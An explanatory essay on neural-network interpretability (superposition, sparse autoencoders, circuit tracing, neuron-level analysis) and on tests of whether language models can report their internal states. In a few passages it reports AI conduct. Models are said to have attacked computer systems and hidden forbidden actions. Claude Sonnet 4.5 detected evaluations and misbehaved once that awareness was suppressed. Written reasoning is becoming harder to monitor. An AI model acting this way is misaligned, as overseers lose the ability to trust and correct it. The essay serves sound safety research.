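To study a neuron, researchers run many texts or pictures through the network and collect the ones that activate the neuron most. If these are all about baseball, the neuron probably detects baseball. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons *polysemantic* when they seem to detect several unrelated things.

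Language models looked harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used a language model to describe neurons, and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

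### Storing three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, so each feature can have its own direction, like clock hands pointing to 12, 4 and 8.

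Neither of the two neurons means anything by itself, so a later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. If only the feature at 4 is active, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. A neuron that turns negative sums into zero then removes the false readings. But if the features at 4 and 8 are both active, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out. So the scheme works only if the features are rarely active together.

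Larger networks have room for many more features. Two random directions in Llama's 16,384-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps partly cancel and add noise of about √100/128, or 8% of the strength of the feature that a later layer reads. With 10,000 active features, the noise would reach 78%. A network could therefore store far more than 16,384 features, as long as only a few hundred are active at once.

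In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed that small networks trained on artificial data overlap features that are rarely active together. Many researchers concluded that large models do the same, and that reading a model requires separating its features first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features in one layer. It takes the layer's activations, x, and computes a strength for each of its own features, f₁, f₂ and so on, setting any negative strength to zero. Each feature also has a direction of length 1, written d₁, d₂ and so on. The autoencoder multiplies each strength by the matching direction and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to rebuild the activations:

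x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part penalizes the use of features, with strength λ, so that most of them stay at zero.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), b is zero and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could use a separate feature for each number, with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. If it has a feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that feature alone, with a strength of 5, for a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favors features that match combinations the model often produces. The penalty on strength also makes this kind of autoencoder systematically understate how strong its features are. In this example, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 makes the copy slightly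 wrong but reduces the loss to 0.4975. Newer designs fix the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so researchers can predict what at least some features do from their labels.

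### Errors, seeds and random networks

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the real activations with its output, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, reports that this kind of error "shows no signs of going away".

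The features also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that two runs shared only about 30% of their features. This fits the earlier finding that larger autoencoders have less overlap in their features. It suggests that the features are not simply the model's own parts, since two runs should then mostly find the same ones.

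Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were random. Many of the features were about as easy to describe, by the usual automatic scores, as features from trained models. A random network hasn't learned anything, but it still passes on information about its input. The word "dog" produces different activations from "cat", so an autoencoder can find a "dog" feature. An easily labeled feature may therefore reflect the text more than the model.

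Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned most about them by trying to use them. Detectors built from a few clear features mostly failed to beat ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of text, contrary to the team's expectation. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making a model forget something. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's work, Nanda says simpler tools did better whenever researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person.

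Even a perfect list of features would not show which connections between them are useful to the model. In the example with two neurons, a later layer that reads the feature at 12 gets −0.5 whenever the feature at 4 is active, although the two may be unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. These connections can look as important as useful ones. To study interference weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps.

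### Tracing one prompt at a time

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that tries to show how a model gets from a question to an answer for a single prompt. A list of features doesn't show this. Circuit tracing replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to it at that layer and all later ones.

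By itself, the stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same next token as the model only about half the time. So for each prompt, the researchers record which tokens the model's attention steps drew on and keep that fixed. They also add a correction at every layer for the features' errors. The patched stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. The researchers draw these effects as a graph, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

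For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They made this change in Haiku itself, so the result is evidence about the model and not only the stand-in.

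Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even in those cases, the graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. The reported success rate is especially useful because researchers mostly publish their successes.

Because these graphs hold attention fixed, they can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which may be the most interesting part of an answer. They also don't explain the corrections, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. Inactive features don't appear, even if the answer depended on something suppressing them. A graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. The toy test in which a transcoder replaced several steps with shortcuts suggests that a neat graph can also be wrong.

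The stand-ins are also very large. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the transcoder for GPT-2 Small has 589,824 features, or 16 for every neuron it replaces. By a rough count, the transcoder has 3.4 billion weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small itself.

Some researchers therefore went back to the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons and found that these circuits needed no more active parts than those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also found small sets of neurons for each step in getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Their method uses the model's own neurons, so it avoids the unexplained error that comes from replacing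 them with a stand-in.

### The case that networks are already clean

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field was wrong to abandon neurons. He had helped produce the evidence against them and now thinks he misread it.

Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, whose neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Another famous example seemed to show the network storing a car feature among dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

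He also retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds of car. If networks used superposition to save space, the smaller ones should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

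Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training shows how each trigger led to the next, though the triggers might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

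His estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two *poles* separately because they can have different jobs. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so that would still be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

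The estimate depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be included. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata admits this and doesn't want anyone to take the number too precisely. He also says that bad tools made some jobs look unrelated. The *Titanic* neuron often detects that the word "boat" is about to appear, but a tool that looked only at earlier words missed this.

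The history of the "iy" neuron is good evidence because its stages can be observed. Without such a history, it is easy to see two triggers and call them related, because a clever person can link almost any two things. It would help to know how often judges find a connection between triggers taken at random from different neurons. The InceptionV1 results are a stronger challenge to superposition, because the two explanations predict different things about small networks. But InceptionV1 is an image model, so the results don't show how much language models overlap features.

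Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Switching off most of the neurons

The essay presented its view as a working hypothesis. On November 10, 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reported measurements from tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts. At each layer, a router selects a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

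The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. At each layer and for each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Under the scaling law in the earlier example, making a model about a quarter smaller would raise its loss by a similar amount.

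To find out what each neuron does, they then took many occasions when it was active and traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later ones used its output. They grouped occasions that used similar connections into *modes*. This is better than comparing only the texts, because the network can use a neuron in the same way on two very different texts. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons had several unrelated roles.

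AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then tested. A language model given only a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with these estimates, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off, in the range where it was strongly active. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

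That last result is impressive because an explanation that only summarized known examples would be unlikely to lead to a more extreme one. The 95% is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. The description "mentions of Colorado" would separate nearly any passage about Colorado from a random one, but it might be wrong about passages that mention Wyoming.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, argues that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. People want to understand models largely to anticipate surprising behavior, so an explanation has to work in unfamiliar situations and be more informative than simply reading the prompt. The post suggests testing patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and attempts to get around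 a model's safety training.

### What the critics said

Some researchers called the essay a major moment in the history of science, while others thought it changed very little. The summary of the MIT Technology Review report gives three critical reactions. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of ARC, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

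Potts's criticism was fairer in October than after the November paper, which tested several of the claims but not the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. Hilton's number is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure understanding as a percentage. But his group had explained only part of a network with 432 weights, so his demanding standard isn't surprising. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far, that he has not found a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

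The most detailed criticism so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which studied 23 open models. Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter came from one model, so this study measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were *dense*, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose much faster than the share fell:

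| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 286,000 neurons would need 33 days to get through a single token. Most of these neurons probably have little to do with any particular question about the answer, since Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits. Still, the length of a full explanation depends on how many neurons are in use, and "sparse" describes only their share of the total.

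The study also recalculated Goodfire's own result. The original figure of 7.8% left out the neurons in the shared expert, which all stayed on. With those included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the rest lowers the figure to 12%. That is still a small share, and the correction doesn't overturn the finding.

Neurons in experts can also look more specialized than they are. For example, if the router sends an expert only legal text, the expert's neurons will seem to specialize in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model Goodfire tested may be different, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate next.

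### What a neuron adds to the model

A neuron can have several triggers, but whenever it is active, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. On November 23, 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's Fellows Program and a colleague at Anthropic published two studies of both the triggers and these outputs.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic to anyone who misses the shared name. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of when it activates didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still mean different things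 on different occasions, but a reader who knows the context can usually tell which meaning applies.

They also answered two other objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so researchers don't need a new dictionary for each layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact may be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

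In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as detectors trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behavior that someone had hidden in a model by fine-tuning it, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. Neurons did fairly well on these tasks without any extra training, which matters because sparse autoencoders had disappointed Google DeepMind on similar tasks.

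### Describing neurons and understanding a model

If Cammarata's 90% is right, someone could look up nearly any neuron in a model and read what it does. That would be a great improvement on 2023, but it would not by itself explain how the model writes a proof or decides to refuse a request. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the MOS 6502, where facts about single transistors didn't together explain how the chip worked.

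Much of explaining a model is explaining how its parts combine. Llama's 6.7 million neurons all add their outputs to the same 16,384 numbers, about 410 neurons for each number. The outputs have to overlap, so interference would remain a problem even if every neuron had a single clear job. Neuron descriptions also leave out the attention steps. Small errors in the descriptions add up over a chain of steps. If each description in a chain of ten were right 95% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

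An average can also hide the behavior that people most want to find. Suppose a model does something unusual on one token in 1,000, and switching off its weakly active neurons almost eliminates this behavior, raising the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss would rise by only 0.01. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.5%, well within Goodfire's 2.9%. So a simplified model could predict ordinary text almost as well as the original but fail to reproduce a rare and dangerous behavior.

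The descriptions can still help researchers decide where to look and which neurons to change, and researchers can test predictions based on an explanation built from them. People already have a fair account of the main steps for the best-studied prompts, such as the one about Dallas, but not for most of what a large model does.

### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and found that most existing methods struggled with the behavior that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning and the use of outside tools. It also noted that when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

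The team now chooses a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first and judges the work by whether it helps. Its favorite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behavior, but the model had become very good at detecting tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. With this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside Sonnet, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

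Google DeepMind's team said that complete reverse engineering might work with more time and investment, and called it one bet among several. But the team wants researchers to make predictions that can fail, because it found that a technical score could easily be improved for months without teaching them much.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, partly for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly sought a full account of neural networks but now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account had proved difficult, and the need for partial ones had become more urgent. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led to this.

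People usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better ways to monitor activations directly. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

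## Tests of whether language models can report their own internal states

Asking a model what it is doing takes seconds, compared with hours to trace a circuit. If the answers were accurate, people would need much less reverse engineering. But a model that learned from people's descriptions of their own thoughts can produce convincing descriptions of itself whether or not they are true.

### Claude's account of its own addition

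In 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the first path puts the answer from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: 6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. The circuits they had traced used a different method. Claude's answer was a confabulation, a plausible but false account given without any intent to deceive. The explanation probably differed from the computation because the model learned to add by predicting correct digits but learned to explain addition from text by people who carry the 1, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

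People confabulate too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behavior often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Both groups were probably relying on common sense about why people do things.

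### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection, three of which are that a model's description of its state be accurate, grounded and internal. Claude's account of addition was not accurate. A description is grounded if it would change when the state it describes changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what its training taught it to say. A description is internal if the state influences it without going through the model's output. A model that notices it has been writing strangely and concludes that something is wrong with it does not meet this condition, because it learned this from text that anyone can read.

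The last condition is that the model must register the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate, but the model recognized nothing before it produced the word. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence about this condition.

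Many researchers also require privileged access. For example, you can know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behavior. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) say in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model has strict privileged access to a fact if its internal states contain the fact and the model can access it, but nobody who sees only the model's input and output text can reliably infer it. A definition by Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

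Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection. Every computation in a network uses its activations, but nobody calls it introspection when a model judges a review to be positive. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got unusually large would often be right. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states *as* its own states, but they admit that they have no direct test for this. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's reports probably doesn't need that evidence, because reports can be reliable without such a representation.

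### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the text "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the text by itself to check its prediction.

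At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. They tested both on new kinds of text. If only the examples mattered, the two should have done about equally well.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the results. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still short of Llama's own 48.5%.

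To change the behavior of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself, the researchers also fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with earlier layers starting to work out "Fuji" and later layers picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't write a whole story in a single pass through its layers. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which is more useful to know than the second letter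 of a response. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Self-simulation also gives a model no advantage over its makers, who can run a copy and read the second letter.

Another possible explanation is that Llama predicts Llama well just because it is more similar to Llama than GPT-4o is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this in a study of 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including some near twins, which were versions of the same model trained with different seeds. The researchers used pairs of almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should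 match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. A model's answers and its probabilities both usually favored the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a model's knowledge of how to use grammar may be partly separate from its knowledge of how to talk about it, as with Claude's addition.

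The two studies don't contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues found little ability without such training. The test is also hard to pass when two models agree on nearly every sentence, because self-knowledge can make a difference only on the few where they disagree. Repeating Binder's training with two seeds of the same model would show more clearly whether a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from anything besides resemblance.

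### Injecting a concept

In Lindsey's experiments, the researcher changes the model's internal state and therefore knows what it should report. To get a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to the residual stream as it answered. The model succeeded only if it named the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

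Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The seven older or smaller Claude models succeeded less often, if at all. None of the nine claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms. Models without chatbot training gave false alarms at least as often as they correctly identified a concept.

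Lindsey tested whether an injection makes Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to any question. When the same concepts were injected during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, it didn't say yes any more often. Another test checked whether the model could have claimed to notice a thought only because this let it mention the injected concept. The instructions allowed it to talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

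In one failed trial, an injection of "ocean" produced a denial of noticing anything, followed by a remark that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, responses described the injected concept as part of the world, for example as a faint speck of dust. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Successful answers often included details about what the injection felt like, which the experiment can't check.

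Another experiment produced both introspection and confabulation. Lindsey edited a conversation so that Claude seemed to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern afterward had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check a word against what it was previously about to say, so its report is causally linked to its internal state, even though the reason it gave was made up.

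### Noticing that something is odd

A model could pass Lindsey's main test by noticing that something was unusual, without recognizing that anyone had changed its activations. To check for this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt, at length, that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. They used open models because only Anthropic has access to the activations of the Claude models Lindsey tested.

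At first, the models could only say that someone had injected a thought or that nothing had happened. For three of them, the table gives the share of trials in which they reported an injection:

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after an obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Reporting an injection may be a reasonable answer to such a strange prompt when there are only two options, so the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had produced results much like Claude's with two options, but with three they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly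 identified 40% of real injections and attributed 38% to a manipulated prompt.

This is good evidence that passing the original test doesn't require a model to recognize changes to its activations, but weaker evidence that the models lack self-knowledge. The obsessive instructions were visible to the models, so a model that missed them may just have been bad at the task. Claude might also do better than these models.

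Singh and colleagues also describe two related studies. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can detect a disturbance without identifying the concept that caused it, and that they often guess common words instead. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B to detect injections, and it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. But such training may teach a model to detect only one type of disturbance.

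Detecting a large disturbance in a model's activations may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a pattern to its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of activations, to answer the same question from the model's activations at the last token.

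Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The comparison isn't fair, because the probe learned from 288 labeled examples and the model had none, but it shows that the information was easy to find long before the model could report it.

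The probe scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, which can't have learned to monitor itself. The attention steps carry traces of a large disturbance to later tokens, and these disturbances were four times the typical size of the activations, so OLMo may have needed to learn only how to read an obvious trace. Its accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers added the pattern, falling to 37.7% when they used layer 6 instead of layer 0.

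### Clues that an outsider could use

Language models have a setting called *temperature* that controls how randomly they choose each token. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. Aoki and colleagues recount that Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald found the model was inferring the temperature from the style of its text. It generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

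This isn't surprising, because the temperature affects the choice of a token only after the network has calculated the probabilities. The setting can affect the activations only through the tokens that the program has already picked.

Singh and colleagues found similar clues in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which seemed to show that models can monitor their own activations. Li Ji-An's team labeled sentences according to the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B, gave the model some labeled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. But a probe given only the numbers from the model's lookup table, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did hardly better than if it had always given the more common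 label.

Aoki and colleagues designed a test without such clues, but it tested whether a model can control its activations, which is harder than reporting them. They told a model to output the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it was supposed to raise. The score came from a probe that used the model's activations to measure, for example, how positive the sentence seemed. In some sessions a more positive reading raised the score, in others it lowered the score, and in the rest the scores were random. Nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured. People can learn to do something similar with feedback from a brain scanner.

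The researchers made 120 comparisons across four open models. In 45 of them, the activations or the model's own judgment of the sentence differed in the rewarded direction by more than chance would explain. The effects were small, and those on the activations were less than half a standard deviation. In the tests on positive and negative sentences, the middle layer's activations became more positive even when the scores were random.

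Some of the 45 results may not involve control. If activations tend to become more positive anyway, scores will be high when positivity is rewarded and low when negativity is rewarded. High scores also make the text of the conversation more positive, which could push the activations further up. The tests on positive and negative sentences made up a third of the comparisons but produced 24 of the 45 results, which fits this explanation.

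### Describing habits learned in training

In other experiments, researchers ask models about their lasting habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behavior to them. According to Lindsey, models that had learned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. Song and colleagues mention another example, in which a model trained to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure.

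These models may not be examining themselves. Lindsey cites a later experiment that produced the same self-descriptions by adding a single trained list of numbers to a model's activations. Lindsey sees this as a sign of introspection, but a simpler explanation fits at least as well. The added numbers could push the model toward "risky" both in its choices and in how it describes itself, like the stimulation that makes a model say "love".

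That explanation works less well for preferences that no single word can describe. Singh and colleagues consider a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result so far. Plunkett's team invented 100 characters, each of whom had to choose between two products of the same kind, such as refrigerators or condos, described by five attributes. They gave each character a random preference from −100 to 100 for each attribute, so one character might care a lot about noise and hardly at all about price. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices that followed these preferences, without stating the preferences.

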